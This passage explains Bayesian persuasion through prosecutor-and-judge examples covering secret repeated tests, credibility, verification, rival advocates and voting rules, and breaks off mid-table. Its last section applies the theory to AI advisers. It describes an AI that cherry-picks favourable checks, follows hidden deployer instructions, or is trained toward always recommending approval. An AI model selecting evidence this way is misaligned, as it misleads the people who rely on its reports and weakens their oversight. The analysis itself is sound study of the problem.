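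Skepticism can also eliminate the equilibrium. If the judge treats the evidence about the car as unexpected too, the prosecutor has to prove guilt completely, and convictions fall to 30. Titova and Zhang note that an equilibrium with full revelation always exists in their model. The seller of the product worth between 0 and 1 faces the same problem. The seller reaches 80 percent of customers if they accept proof that the value is above 0.2, but only 40 percent if they insist on knowing the exact value.

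### Approvers who see only the totals

Sometimes an approver cannot observe a test but can count the results. Many universities publish their grade distributions, and anyone can see how often a credit rating agency gives each rating. Lin and Liu (2022), in *Credible Persuasion*, ask what a sender can achieve if it can secretly change who gets which result but must keep the totals the same.

One example uses the prosecutor's numbers. A dealer has 100 used cars, 30 of them good, and a buyer will buy a car if it is good with probability at least 0.5. The dealer promises to pass all the good cars and 30 of the bad ones, so the buyer expects 60 passes. But the dealer could secretly fail all the good cars and pass 60 bad ones instead. The buyer would still see 60 passes, and the dealer would sell the same number of cars while keeping the good ones, which are worth more unsold than the bad ones.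 The buyer anticipates this and buys nothing. No other test helps, because whenever a pass leads to a sale, the dealer wants to make a similar swap.

Lin and Liu contrast the dealer with a school that wants all its students to find jobs but benefits more from placing the able ones. The proportions and the employer's threshold are the same as in the dealer example. If the school secretly swapped results, weak students would get jobs instead of able ones, which the school does not want. Its promise is therefore believable, and it achieves its full-commitment payoff.

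The prosecutor cares only about the number of convictions and gains nothing by swapping one defendant for another. Lin and Liu show that any test is credible for such a sender, so the judge can rely on the 3/7 investigation after seeing only that 60 percent of results are "guilty". But their results also imply that even a slight preference for convicting innocent people over guilty ones would put the prosecutor in the dealer's position, and the judge would never convict.

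### Secret tests with only the best result shown

A sender with real evidence can run several tests and show only the one that came out best, so it rarely needs to forge or swap anything. Drug companies have done this with clinical trials, and AI developers have done it with private runs on public leaderboards. Arieli and Stewart prove that the sender can still get its full-commitment payoff, even if the approver knows about this practice and sees neither the number of tests nor their design.

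They illustrate this with the buyer who adopts a product only if the probability that it is good is at least 3/4. The prior is 1/2, so the full-commitment adoption rate is 2/3. The sender can always run one test, and after each test it has to stop with a fixed probability, here 1/2. So half of senders can run exactly one test, a quarter exactly two, an eighth exactly three, and so on. The buyer knows these proportions but not how many tests a particular sender ran.

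In equilibrium, the sender uses a test that every good product passes and that 1 in 5 bad products pass. It repeats this test as many times as it can and shows one pass if it gets any. Taken at face value, a pass would raise the probability that the product is good from 1/2 to 5/6, or about 83 percent, because a good product is five times as likely to pass as a bad one.

Bad products often get several attempts. Of every 100 bad products, 50 get a single test, and 10 of those pass. Another 25 get two tests, and 9 of them pass at least once. The other 25 get three or more tests, and about 14 pass at least once. In total, one-third of bad products have a pass to show. The buyer accounts for this by treating a pass as three times as likely from a good product as from a bad one. The posterior probability that a product with a pass is good is then 75 percent, exactly at the threshold. The buyer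 adopts all the good products and one-third of the bad ones, or two-thirds of all products, the same share as under full commitment.

The sender makes up for repeated attempts by using a stricter test. With full commitment, it would use a test that a third of bad products pass. With secret repetition, it uses one that a fifth of them pass, and repetition raises the rate back to a third. If the prosecutor has the same chances of repeating a test, the test's false positive rate must fall from 3/7 to 3/11. Taken at face value, a "guilty" result then implies a 61 percent probability of guilt, but the judge lowers this to 50 percent to account for possible repetition, and convicts 60 of 100 defendants. The approver sees results from a stricter test than under full commitment but makes no better decisions.

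Arieli and Stewart prove the result for any distribution of the number of tests, as long as the sender can always run at least one. It also holds if the sender chooses each test after seeing the results of earlier ones. In general, the result requires the approver to have some response that the sender likes no better, in any state, than the responses it gets under full commitment. This condition always holds when the sender only wants approval, because the approver can say no.

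The condition fails in another of the paper's examples, where the sender wants a bad product accepted and a good one rejected. The sender is equally likely to have one test or two. A sender with a second test can use it to learn the state and then show nothing if the product is good. No equilibrium has the full-commitment outcome, because doing this would then raise the sender's average payoff above the full-commitment payoff, which is impossible.

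Arieli and Stewart also consider senders who may be unable to run any test. Even a small chance of this puts the full-commitment payoff out of the prosecutor's reach. A prosecutor with no results can only stay silent. If the judge convicted after silence, every prosecutor with an unfavorable result would stay silent too, so the judge has to acquit. Some guilty defendants then go free for lack of a test, whereas the 3/7 investigation convicts all of them. The loss is only proportional to the share of prosecutors without a test. If that share is 10 percent, prosecutors overall can win at most 54 convictions on average instead of 60.

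### Why yes-or-no decisions suit a sender without commitment

*Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies a sender who runs one test in public and may then run more in secret. A drug company that registers some trials in advance and can conduct others later is in roughly this position. The approver sees the public result and any later results the sender chooses to show, but does not know how many secret tests the sender could have run.

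Whether the sender can get its full-commitment payoff depends on whether its best test produces "credible" beliefs. A belief is credible if the sender could not gain by revealing any of the states that the belief leaves possible. If a belief is not credible, a sender that can run another test has reason to do so, and the approver has reason to wonder why no further evidence has appeared.

Dai and colleagues give an example in which the approver has three actions, worth 0, 2 and 3 to the sender. The approver takes the action worth 2 when the probability of the good state is between 1/3 and 2/3, and the action worth 3 when it is higher. If the prior is below 1/3, the sender's best test moves the approver's belief to either 0 or 1/3. At 1/3, the sender gets 2. But a sender with a spare test can secretly learn the state and show the result only if the state is good, which yields 3 in the good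 state and still 2 in the bad one.

The approver therefore becomes suspicious when there is no second result. Suppose half of senders have a spare test, and they show its result in the good state but not in the bad state. Seeing no second result then lowers the approver's probability of the good state from 1/3 to 1/5, and the approver rejects.

The prosecutor does not face this problem. The 3/7 investigation leaves the judge's belief in guilt at either zero or 0.5. At zero, the judge is certain the defendant is innocent, so no further evidence could lead to a conviction. At 0.5, the judge already convicts, so proof of guilt would not benefit the prosecutor further. Both beliefs are therefore credible. Dai and colleagues identify this as a case where the sender can attain the full-commitment payoff in some equilibrium, whatever the judge believes about the number of secret tests. In that equilibrium,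 the prosecutor runs the 3/7 investigation publicly and then stops, and the judge takes any additional evidence at face value.

The same reasoning applies to other accept-or-reject decisions when the sender always wants acceptance. The sender's best test leads to rejection only in bad states, so further evidence could not reverse a rejection, and the sender has nothing to gain from more testing after an acceptance. If an intermediate outcome is possible, the sender has a reason to continue testing after a partial success, and the approver's suspicion of that extra testing hurts the sender.

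*Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure*, a 2023 draft by Lou, shows how much a sender can lose when there is an intermediate outcome. In its example, a dean can give a professor no raise, a small raise or a big raise, worth 0, 1 and 6/5 to the professor. The prior probability that the professor's research is good is 1/5. The dean gives a small raise if that probability rises to at least 2/5 and a big one if it rises to at least 4/5. The professor runs experiments secretly and can show a result only by also showing all the earlier ones.

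With full commitment, the professor would choose a test that all good research and 3/8 of bad research pass, and get a small raise half the time. But the dean knows that after a pass the professor would secretly run a conclusive test and show the result only if it was good. The professor's best option is therefore a test that only 1/16 of bad research passes, so that a pass earns a big raise at once. By Bayes' rule, this happens 25 percent of the time (the draft says 40 percent, which does not fit its own numbers). The professor's expected payoff falls from 0.5 to 0.3.

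Uncertainty about the number of tests also matters. If the approver knows that the sender can run exactly three secret tests, the sender can prove it is hiding nothing by running three and showing them all, even if they are uninformative. Dai and colleagues show that a sender gets its full-commitment payoff in every equilibrium when the approver knows how many tests it can run, and can get close to that payoff when the approver is almost certain of the number.

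If the sender's best test produces a belief that is not credible, and the approver thinks many different capacities (the number of tests the sender can run) are about equally likely, the sender's payoff is strictly lower than under full commitment in every equilibrium. A sender with one more test than another can copy the other's strategy and then use the extra test to look for conclusive good news. If an equilibrium gave the sender nearly the full-commitment payoff, each additional test would therefore have to raise the payoff by some minimum amount. With enough possible capacities, these increases would add up to more than the highest payoff available, so no such equilibrium can exist.

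### How skepticism can force full disclosure

In the prosecutor example, Dai and colleagues prove only that some equilibrium produces 60 convictions. They also prove that if there is no upper limit on how many secret tests the sender might be able to run, there is another equilibrium in which the sender reveals everything and the judge convicts only the 30 guilty defendants.

The judge in this equilibrium is extremely skeptical and assumes that the defendant is innocent unless the evidence makes this impossible. A "guilty" result from the 3/7 investigation does not change this assumption, because some innocent defendants get it too. The judge reasons that a prosecutor with another test available would have used it to find out the truth, and would have shown the result if it proved guilt. However many results the prosecutor shows, the prosecutor might be hiding another. The prosecutor's best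 response is to run a conclusive test publicly at the start.

The judge's suspicion and the judge's trust are each consistent with how the prosecutor would respond. If the judge acquits on partial evidence, a prosecutor who has shown partial evidence and has a test left would look for proof and hide a failure. If the judge convicts on partial evidence, the prosecutor has no reason to look further, so the judge can infer nothing from the absence of further evidence. The law, the tests and the preferences are the same in both cases, but the judge is right 100 times when suspicious and 70 times when trusting. The theory does not predict which case will occur, only that the prosecutor gets between 30 and 60 convictions.

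The skeptical equilibrium requires a perfect test, because the skeptical judge never convicts if no available test can rule out innocence. The judge must also be uncertain about the number of tests. A judge who knows that the prosecutor can run only three secret tests, and sees all three, has no reason to suspect a hidden fourth.

The equilibria also depend on how the approver responds to evidence that the sender was never supposed to show. Bayes' rule does not determine what the approver should believe in this case, because the evidence had zero probability. Arieli and Stewart's main theorem uses a weak definition of equilibrium that allows the approver to believe anything after seeing such evidence. A judge who unexpectedly sees conclusive proof of guilt may therefore conclude that the defendant is innocent. Dai and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which the approver must accept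 whatever the evidence proves.

The two definitions give different answers in the three-action example. If the approver can disregard proof of the good state, a sender with a spare test has no reason to look for such proof, so the sender still gets the full-commitment payoff. This seems a poor reason to expect that payoff in practice, since few people would treat conclusive good news as bad news. But Arieli and Stewart show that their theorem also holds when the approver must accept what the evidence proves, provided that a further condition is met. For a sender who only wants a particular action, this condition is equivalent to requiring that beliefs be credible. The prosecutor's case meets it, so the prosecutor still gets 60 convictions when the judge must accept proof.

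The judge's behavior at the threshold matters less in the ordinary case, where conviction and acquittal are each strictly best for the judge at some belief. The prosecutor then gets the same payoff in every equilibrium with full commitment, and a very small chance of tampering barely changes it. *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2024) gives an example where the judge's behavior at the threshold matters a great deal, even with full commitment. A judge can sentence a guilty defendant to life in prison or to death and considers the two equally just, while the prosecutor prefers an acquittal to an execution. If the judge chooses death, the investigation that would normally be best for the prosecutor becomes the worst.

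### Judges who take the shown result at face value

All of these judges understand how the prosecutor selects evidence, but a naive judge assumes that the prosecutor ran one test and reported the result. Suppose the prosecutor secretly runs the 3/7 test three times on each defendant and shows the judge a "guilty" result if there is one. Guilty defendants always test "guilty". An innocent defendant tests "innocent" all three times with probability (4/7)³, or about 0.19, so about 57 of the 70 innocent defendants get at least one "guilty" result. The judge therefore convicts about 87 of 100 defendants and is right in only about 43 cases, whereas a judge who ignored the evidence and acquitted everyone would be right in 70.

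A sophisticated judge who knew about the three runs would work out that only 30 of those 87 defendants are guilty, a posterior of 0.34, and would acquit them all. To win any convictions, the prosecutor would need a test that wrongly flags at most 17 percent of innocent defendants per run. The table gives the figures for other numbers of secret runs, rounded to whole numbers.

| Secret runs per defendant | Convictions by a naive judge (3/7 test) | Correct verdicts by a naive judge | Highest false positive rate at which a sophisticated judge convicts |
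|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 70 | 43% |
| 2 | 77 | 53 | 24% |
| 3 | 87 | 43 | 17% |
| 5 | 96 | 34 | 11% |
| 10 | 100 | 30 | 5% |

If the prosecutor uses the test in the last column, a sophisticated judge convicts 60 defendants and reaches the right verdict in 70 cases, regardless of the number of runs. A naive judge's verdicts get worse with each additional run, until the judge convicts almost everyone.

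A judge who suspects repeated runs can still discount the evidence too little. Suppose the prosecutor runs the 24 percent test three times but the judge believes there were two runs, in which case the test would be just accurate enough to justify conviction. The judge then convicts about 70 defendants, 40 of them innocent, and is right 60 times. A judge who ignored the evidence and acquitted everyone would be right 70 times.

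## How an approver can obtain better evidence

The prosecutor's best investigation raises the judge's belief in guilt only to 0.5, because that is all the judge requires. The judge can get better evidence only by giving the prosecutor a reason to raise that belief further. A stricter standard, a secret threshold, an easy way of checking, a rival advocate and a panel of several judges can each do this, at least under some conditions.

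The examples below return to a prosecutor who chooses the investigation and must report its result honestly. As before, 30 of 100 defendants are guilty, and the judge considers both kinds of error equally bad. The judge's loss from a wrong verdict is 1.

### Announcing a stricter standard

Suppose the judge announces in advance that a conviction requires a 0.9 probability of guilt. The prosecutor can then let only 1 in 21 innocent defendants test "guilty", which is about 3 of the 70. Convictions fall from 60 to 33, and the judge decides about 97 percent of cases correctly instead of 70 percent.

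The stricter standard frees no guilty defendants, because the prosecutor's best test still detects all of them. It only removes wrongful convictions.

The judge, however, has a reason to break the promise. If the prosecutor presents evidence that puts the probability of guilt at 0.6, a judge who sticks to the standard and acquits will be wrong 60 percent of the time, so convicting is the better choice. A prosecutor who expects the judge to convict anyway will go back to the 3/7 investigation, and the judge will again be right about only 70 defendants. The standard therefore has to bind the judge, for example through a law or through a reputation that the judge would lose by making exceptions.

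Another way to make the standard binding is to limit what the judge sees. In *Bayesian Elicitation*, Whitmeyer (2019) studies receivers who deliberately limit what they can observe of a sender's message, and finds that under broad conditions this works as well as committing to a decision rule. In the prosecutor's case, a clerk could examine the evidence and tell the judge only whether it puts the probability of guilt at 0.9 or above. The probability of guilt averages 0.3 across all cases, so it averages at most 0.3 across those that fall short of 0.9, whatever investigation the prosecutor chose. The judge therefore wants to acquit in all of those cases. But this fails if the judge can ask the clerk for details.

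A standard can also be too high. In the example of an investigation that detects 90 percent of the guilty and wrongly implicates 10 percent of the innocent, a positive result puts the probability of guilt at 27/34, or about 0.79. If the prosecutor has nothing better, a standard of 0.9 leads to no convictions, and the judge decides 70 of the 100 cases correctly. With a standard of exactly 27/34, the prosecutor would have to report that investigation's results in full to get any convictions, and the judge would decide 90 cases correctly. To choose the best standard, the judge has to know what tests are possible.

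The wording of the standard also matters, because a standard for a single result is weaker than a standard for the posterior, which has to allow for hidden runs. Suppose the judge requires a test that wrongly flags no more than 1 in 21 innocent defendants, but cannot see how often the prosecutor runs it. If the prosecutor secretly runs it three times per defendant, about 14 percent of innocent defendants get at least one "guilty" result. The judge then convicts about 40 people, about 10 of them innocent, so only about 76 percent of convictions are correct.

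### Standards for senders with unknown tests

In *Screening for Choice Sets*, Gan and Li (2026) study an approver who does not know which tests the sender can run. In their example, each sender has a best test, which is equally accurate in both states, and can also run any less informative one. The approver can check a test the sender discloses but cannot discover one the sender hides.

With the prosecutor's numbers, a test that is right 70 percent of the time gives 42 "guilty" results per 100 defendants. A test that is right 90 percent of the time gives 34, and a perfect test gives 30. More accurate tests give fewer "guilty" results because most defendants are innocent. If the judge always insisted on the most accurate test disclosed and then followed its results, a prosecutor with a perfect test would hide it and use the 70 percent one.

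A judge who knew which tests the prosecutor had could get the best one by refusing to convict anyone unless the prosecutor offered it. Gan and Li call this policy "shoot-the-agent". It doesn't work when the judge can't tell whether the prosecutor is hiding a good test or never had one.

In the example of a prosecutor and a judge, the judge's best policy is a quota combined with a minimum standard. The judge promises to convict a fixed share of defendants, starting with those against whom the evidence is strongest, but never anyone whose probability of guilt is below 0.5. The quota is the same for every prosecutor who can meet the standard, so a prosecutor gains nothing by hiding a better test.

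Suppose the quota is 36 convictions per 100 defendants. A prosecutor with a perfect test can get the 30 guilty defendants and 6 innocent ones convicted, so the judge is right 94 times. With a minimum standard of 0.5 and no quota, the same prosecutor would win 60 convictions and the judge would be right 70 times. If the prosecutor's best test is right only 80 percent of the time, the quota still raises the judge's correct verdicts from 70 to about 79.

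This policy also works only if the judge can commit to it. The 80 percent test gives 38 "guilty" results, each with a 63 percent probability of guilt, and under the quota the judge must acquit two of these defendants, whom a judge deciding case by case would convict. Gan and Li also assume that a sender who can fill the quota in several ways picks the one best for the approver. A prosecutor with a perfect test could fill a quota of 36 just as well with the 3/7 investigation, so the judge's gain depends on this assumption or on some small reward for better evidence.

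### Keeping the threshold secret

A prosecutor who does not know the judge's threshold cannot design evidence that exactly meets it. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.8. Stronger evidence is more likely to persuade the judge, but fewer defendants test "guilty". The table shows how the prosecutor fares per 100 defendants at several strengths of evidence.

| Probability of guilt after a "guilty" result | Defendants with that result | Chance that the judge convicts | Expected convictions |
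|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60 | 25% | 15 |
| 0.6 | 50 | 50% | 25 |
| 0.7 | 43 | 75% | 32 |
| 0.8 | 37.5 | 100% | 37.5 |

The prosecutor does best by aiming at 0.8, the top of the range. A judge whose threshold is 0.5 then gets evidence that correctly classifies 92.5% of defendants, without promising anything. Only a judge with a threshold of exactly 0.8 gains nothing from the evidence.

If judges keep secret how cautious they are, the prosecutor gains nothing by asking them and tailoring the investigation to their answers. Kolotilin, Mylovanov and colleagues (2016) prove this in *Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver*. When the receiver has two actions and payoffs are linear in the state, a single experiment that everyone sees does as well for the sender as any scheme that depends on the receiver's report. The result fails if the receiver has more than two actions.

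Kolotilin and colleagues also consider states that vary continuously, such as a product's value. For many common distributions of the buyer's threshold, the seller does best by revealing the exact value of every product below some cutoff and giving all products above it the same favorable rating. If every possible buyer becomes more demanding, the cutoff rises and the seller reveals more.

Keeping the threshold secret does not always produce better evidence, because the effect depends on which thresholds the sender considers likely. Suppose the judge's threshold is either 0.5 or 0.8, and the prosecutor thinks there is a 90 percent chance that it is 0.5. Aiming at 0.5 then gives 54 expected convictions, while aiming at 0.8 gives 37.5. The prosecutor therefore aims at 0.5, and a judge with the 0.8 threshold acquits everyone. Aiming at 0.8 becomes worthwhile only if the probability of the stricter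 judge is at least 37.5 percent.

Each decision also reveals information about a secret threshold. If a judge convicts when the evidence puts the probability of guilt at 0.6, the prosecutor learns that the threshold is no higher than 0.6. A prosecutor who always tests the middle of the remaining range can narrow a range of 0.4 to 0.8 to a width of about 0.01 after five verdicts.

Senders can learn even when the receiver has a second source of information, such as a review site, that the sender never sees. In *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers*, Vurankaya and Topcu (2026) present an algorithm that learns how this source behaves by observing only whether each receiver says yes or no. As decisions accumulate, its average loss per decision, compared with a sender who knew how the source behaves from the start, shrinks toward zero.

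Assigning cases at random to judges with different thresholds avoids part of this problem. The prosecutor can learn how thresholds vary across the court, but not which judge will hear the next case, and the calculation in the table requires only that the judge's identity stay secret.

### Being able to check

Suppose the judge can pay 0.1 for a check that reveals the truth about a defendant. After a "guilty" result from the 3/7 investigation, convicting without a check is wrong half the time, so the check is well worth the 0.1. Checking clears the 30 innocent defendants who got that result, which leaves the prosecutor with 30 convictions.

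The prosecutor can do better by making the judge confident enough to convict without a check. A judge who thinks the defendant is guilty with probability *q* expects to lose 1 − *q* by convicting without a check, so will not pay 0.1 for one once *q* reaches 0.9. The prosecutor therefore chooses an investigation that brings the judge's belief to either 0 or 0.9. With this investigation, the prosecutor wins 33 convictions, and the judge is right about 97 times without paying for a check.

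In general, a perfect check that costs *c* has the same effect as a binding standard of 1 − *c*, as long as *c* is below 0.5. Unlike an announced standard, the check requires no promise, because a judge who saw evidence that put the probability of guilt at 0.6 would prefer to check. When *c* is 0.1, the judge's expected loss per defendant falls from 0.3 to about 0.03, which is also less than the loss of 0.1 from checking every defendant without the prosecutor's help.

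Matysková and Montes (2021), in *Bayesian Persuasion With Costly Information Acquisition*, prove a more general version. Their receiver can buy any amount of additional information and pays according to how much it reduces uncertainty. The sender can always do at least as well by supplying whatever the receiver would have learned, so there is an equilibrium in which the receiver never buys anything. Cheaper information never benefits the sender, and it never hurts the receiver if there are two states, two actions and a sender who gains from persuasion.

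With more than two actions, making information easier to acquire can hurt the receiver. In one example from Matysková and Montes, the sender prefers a moderate action, but a receiver who is sure of the state would choose an extreme one. The sender therefore reveals just little enough to keep the receiver's choice moderate. As further information becomes easier to acquire, the receiver needs less reason to look for it, so the sender has to provide weaker evidence to avoid prompting a search, and the receiver ends up knowing less. The sender reveals everything only when information is very easy to acquire.

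A cheap but unreliable check can also leave the receiver worse off in a plain accept-or-reject decision. Matysková and Montes credit Bizzotto, Rüdiger and Vigier with showing that a receiver may prefer a worse test to a better one when the test has a fixed accuracy and a fixed fee. For example, suppose that with the prosecutor's numbers, the judge's check is right 80 percent of the time.

- If the check costs 0.1, the judge will use it at any belief between 0.3 and 0.7. The prosecutor prefers to prevent this and presents evidence that brings the judge's belief to zero or 0.7. The judge convicts 43 defendants, pays nothing for checks and is right 87 times.
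- If the check costs 0.05, the judge will use it at any belief between 0.25 and 0.75. The prosecutor now presents strong evidence (0.75) against only 10 defendants and leaves the judge's belief at 0.25 for the other 90. The judge checks all 90, and the check wrongly implicates about 13 or 14 innocent people. The judge convicts about 41 or 42 defendants in total, is right only about 79 or 80 times, and has also paid for 90 checks.

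Halving the fee nearly doubles the judge's total loss, from about 13 to 25 per 100 defendants. The prosecutor gains by letting the judge rely on a test with many false positives, and the judge relies on it because checking is no worse than acquitting for each individual defendant.

So far the prosecutor's investigation has cost nothing. In *Persuasion under the Threat of Verification*, Lukyanov and Safaryan (2025) assume that more informative evidence costs the sender more, and that the cost of a perfect check varies among receivers. They find that cheaper checks can lead the sender to stop providing evidence, which leaves both sides worse off.

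Their formulas apply to the prosecutor's case. Suppose the cost of a check is spread evenly across judges from zero to 0.625, and the 3/7 investigation costs the prosecutor the equivalent of 13 convictions per 100 defendants. The prosecutor still runs the investigation. Judges check 48 of the 60 defendants who test "guilty", and their only wrong decisions are to convict 6 innocent defendants whom they did not check.

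Now suppose the highest cost of a check falls to 0.5. Without an investigation, judges will check 60 of the 100 defendants on their own and convict 18. That is now enough for the prosecutor to stop investigating and save the expense. Judges check more often, but they make 12 wrong decisions instead of 6, and their total loss, including the cost of checks, rises from 18 to 21. Lukyanov and Safaryan show that such losses occur for a range of costs at any prior below the threshold. They occur only when evidence is so expensive that the sender is already close to not providing it.

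If judges can share what they find, each has less reason to pay for a check, since a colleague may do it. In the same model, wider sharing can reduce how much the judges learn in total but still leave them better off on average, because they pay for fewer checks.

### Hearing a rival advocate

A defense lawyer wants acquittals as much as the prosecutor wants convictions. If both can run any test they like, and both must report the results, the judge learns the truth about every defendant.

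Suppose some combination of results leaves the judge unsure about a defendant. If the judge's belief in guilt is 0.5 or higher, the judge will convict, and the defense can gain by adding a test that reveals the truth, because the defendant might be innocent. If the belief is below 0.5, the judge will acquit, and the prosecutor can gain by adding the same test, because the defendant might be guilty. One side always wants to reveal more, so the only stable outcome leaves no doubt. For example, the 3/7 investigation gives 60 "guilty" results, and a conclusive test by the defense clears the 30 innocent people among them.

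This argument requires that each side can investigate exactly the cases the other side's evidence leaves uncertain. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017), in *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces*, assume this by letting every sender choose a test correlated in any way with the others'. Full revelation can also occur without that assumption. Ravindran and Cui (2020), in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, give the senders conditionally independent experiments, meaning that once the state is fixed, one side's result doesn't help predict the other's. With two states and directly opposed senders, every equilibrium still reveals the truth as long as the senders care at all about what the receiver learns.

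A second sender whose interests are not opposed to the first's may add nothing. Two prosecutors who both want convictions have no reason to improve on the 3/7 investigation. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017) identifies a condition on the tests available to each sender that guarantees competing senders provide at least as much information as they would if they colluded. Without that condition, competition leaves the receiver less informed than collusion would for some preferences.

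An opponent with limited resources helps the approver only partly. Suppose the defense sees the prosecutor's results and has one tool, a check that clears half of innocent defendants and never clears a guilty one. It can use the check as it is or not at all. The prosecutor still does best with the 3/7 investigation. The defense checks the 60 defendants who test "guilty" and clears 15 of the 30 innocent ones. The judge convicts the other 45 and is right about 85 of the 100 defendants, up from 70 without the check.

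Rivals may also be unable to test each other's claims, as when several applicants want the same grant and each can provide evidence only about their own proposal. *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020) analyzes this case with identical senders and finds that each reveals more as the number of rivals grows, but that disclosure becomes complete only as that number approaches infinity. A single well-equipped opponent who wants a no can therefore be more useful to an approver than many competitors who each want a yes for themselves. People also seem to reveal more when they compete. In a laboratory experiment that Wu and Ye (2021) report in a paper also titled *Competition in Persuasion*, two rival senders disclosed more in total than a single sender did.

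### Requiring more votes

When a group makes the decision, the voting rule affects what evidence it gets. In Alonso and Câmara's three-voter example, a proposal gives one voter a payoff of 1.1 and the other two −1 each, and a politician wins a majority by identifying only one of the losers.

The other two voters each expect to gain 0.05, which is enough for them to vote yes. The proposal always passes, even though a majority would reject it with either no information or full information. The politician succeeds by assembling a different majority for each test result.

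Under a unanimity rule, the identified loser votes no and the proposal fails. No other test could get it passed. The three payoffs add up to −0.9 whoever the winner is, so at least one voter expects to lose, whatever belief the voters share.

The politician can exploit simple majority rule even when voters disagree much less. In another of Alonso and Câmara's examples, three voters agree on how to rank three states and on which one justifies approval. The politician first runs a test whose good result pleases everyone but persuades only one voter. A second test then splits the remaining cases into two groups, one persuading the second voter and the other persuading the third. The second test makes both of these voters worse off. Alonso and Câmara prove that under simple majority rule, the politician's influence never makes a majority of voters better off.

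Requiring more votes improves the evidence when it makes a stricter voter decisive. Suppose three judges decide the prosecutor's cases together, with thresholds of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9. Under majority rule, the prosecutor needs only the first two votes and aims to meet the 0.5 threshold, which produces 60 convictions, half of them wrong. If the judges must be unanimous, the prosecutor has to meet the 0.9 threshold, and convictions fall to 33, of which 3 are wrong.

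All three judges prefer unanimity here, including the most lenient one. The lenient judge gives up no correct convictions, because the prosecutor's test still detects every guilty defendant. Unanimity also solves the problem with announcing a higher standard, which is that a judge sitting alone with a threshold of 0.5 will be tempted to convict when the evidence puts the probability of guilt at 0.6. The strictest member of the panel will not be tempted, and the others cannot convict without that member's vote.

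Alonso and Câmara show that every voter prefers unanimity to any other rule if voters rank the states in the same order and would all agree on the right decision once they knew the state. If voters share the ranking but would not always agree on the decision, a majority still prefers any supermajority rule to a simple majority, provided that a majority would reject the proposal without evidence.

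When the second condition fails, unanimity can be too strict. Suppose one of the three judges opposes the law in question and would acquit even a defendant who is certainly guilty. No evidence can then produce a unanimous conviction, so the prosecutor has no reason to investigate, and all 30 guilty defendants go free. Alonso and Câmara describe the choice of voting rule as a trade-off between control and information, because a stricter rule can bring better evidence but gives individual voters more power to block good proposals.

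Limited tests cause the same problem here as with an announced standard. If the best available investigation can raise the probability of guilt only to 0.79, the judge with a threshold of 0.9 never votes to convict. A panel that must be unanimous therefore acquits everyone, whereas one that decides by majority could have convicted on the available evidence.

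## What the theory implies when an AI selects the evidence

An AI adviser can take the prosecutor's place in all of these examples. It may read a whole case file, loan application or codebase and show only a few items to the person who decides. If the AI favors approval, how much it can gain this way depends first on whether it can commit in advance to a rule for choosing what to show. Writers who apply the theory to AI disagree about whether it can.

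### Does an AI adviser have commitment?

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, assume that the commitment model fits an AI. A developer fixes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, before any user arrives. Unlike a human prosecutor, the model then applies the same rule to every case, and anyone with access can run it thousands of times to learn the rule. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) also favors the commitment model, arguing that when developers train chatbots by rewarding answers people rate highly, the chatbots' words become a signal designed to persuade rather than cheap talk.

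Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) take the opposite view in *Truthful AI Advisors*. They treat an AI adviser's statements as cheap talk, because the adviser speaks after it has seen the case and cannot bind itself to a policy that the listener can verify. But their results fit a fixed rule better than cheap talk. They gave eight language models a number and a payoff for making the listener overestimate it by a set amount. Most reports were the true number plus that amount, so a listener who knew this could subtract the amount to recover the true number.

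Fixed weights meet only part of the theory's commitment requirement, because the approver must also know the rule the AI uses to select evidence. A company that deploys a model can add instructions that the approver never sees, and an update can replace the version the approver tested. In *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (2025), an AI persuader explains within the conversation how its signals relate to the facts. This helps only if the approver can check the explanation against the AI's behavior.

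Knowing that an AI's weights are fixed also doesn't tell us which rule training will produce. Suppose an AI is rewarded in training whenever a panel of judges convicts. As long as the panel's reactions stay the same, reporting "guilty" for one more innocent defendant always increases the reward, so training pushes the AI toward reporting "guilty" every time. A prosecutor who couldn't commit to an investigation would do the same. Training would favor the 3/7 investigation only if the judges in training adjusted their reactions to the AI's overall record.

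Which result applies therefore depends on what the approver knows and can check. The table shows approvals per 100 proposals when 30 are sound and the threshold is 0.5.

| The approver's situation | Result that applies | Approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the AI's rule, which stays fixed | Full commitment | 60 |
| Sees only how often the AI recommends approval | Credible persuasion | 60, if the AI is indifferent to which proposals win |
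| Can check what the AI shows but not what it hides | Unraveling or secret tests | 30 to 60, depending on the approver's skepticism |
| Can check nothing and does not know the rule | Cheap talk | 0 |
| Takes whatever the AI shows at face value | None of the above | Up to 100 |

The second row applies Lin and Liu's result to an organization that logs its AI's recommendations. If the log shows that the AI recommends 60 percent of proposals, at most half of those recommendations can be right, since only 30 in 100 proposals are sound. But as with the used-car dealer, the log would look the same if all the recommendations were wrong, so the organization still needs to check how some of the approved proposals turned out.

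### Ten checks, three shown

We can easily calculate how much an approver loses by not knowing how the AI selects evidence. Suppose a proposal is sound with probability 0.5, and an AI runs ten independent checks on it. Each check passes with probability 0.8 if the proposal is sound and 0.4 if it is not. Whenever at least three checks pass, the AI shows the approver three of the passes and nothing else.

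A naive approver reasons that each pass is twice as likely from a sound proposal as from an unsound one, so three passes multiply the odds that the proposal is sound by 8. This raises the probability from 50 percent to 8/9, or 89 percent. A sophisticated approver considers how often the AI would be able to show three passes. It could do so for almost every sound proposal, but also for 83 percent of unsound ones, so seeing three passes raises the probability that the proposal is sound only from 50 to 55 percent.

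With a threshold of 0.75, the naive approver accepts about 92 of every 100 proposals, 42 of them unsound. At that threshold, a wrong acceptance is three times as bad as a wrong rejection, so the approver would do better by rejecting every proposal. An approver who saw all ten results would accept proposals with at least seven passes and decide 91 of 100 cases correctly.

Under other rules, the same three passes can lead to very different probabilities that the proposal is sound. If the AI had picked the three checks before running them, the probability would be 89 percent. If the AI shows every pass it gets, and the approver knows that it ran ten checks, then three passes imply seven failures and the probability is about 0.4 percent. An approver who allows for selection but thinks the AI ran only four checks arrives at 82 percent and accepts.

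An approver who knows that there are ten checks can demand more passes.

| Passes the AI must show | Naive belief | Correct belief | Sound proposals that qualify | Unsound proposals that qualify |
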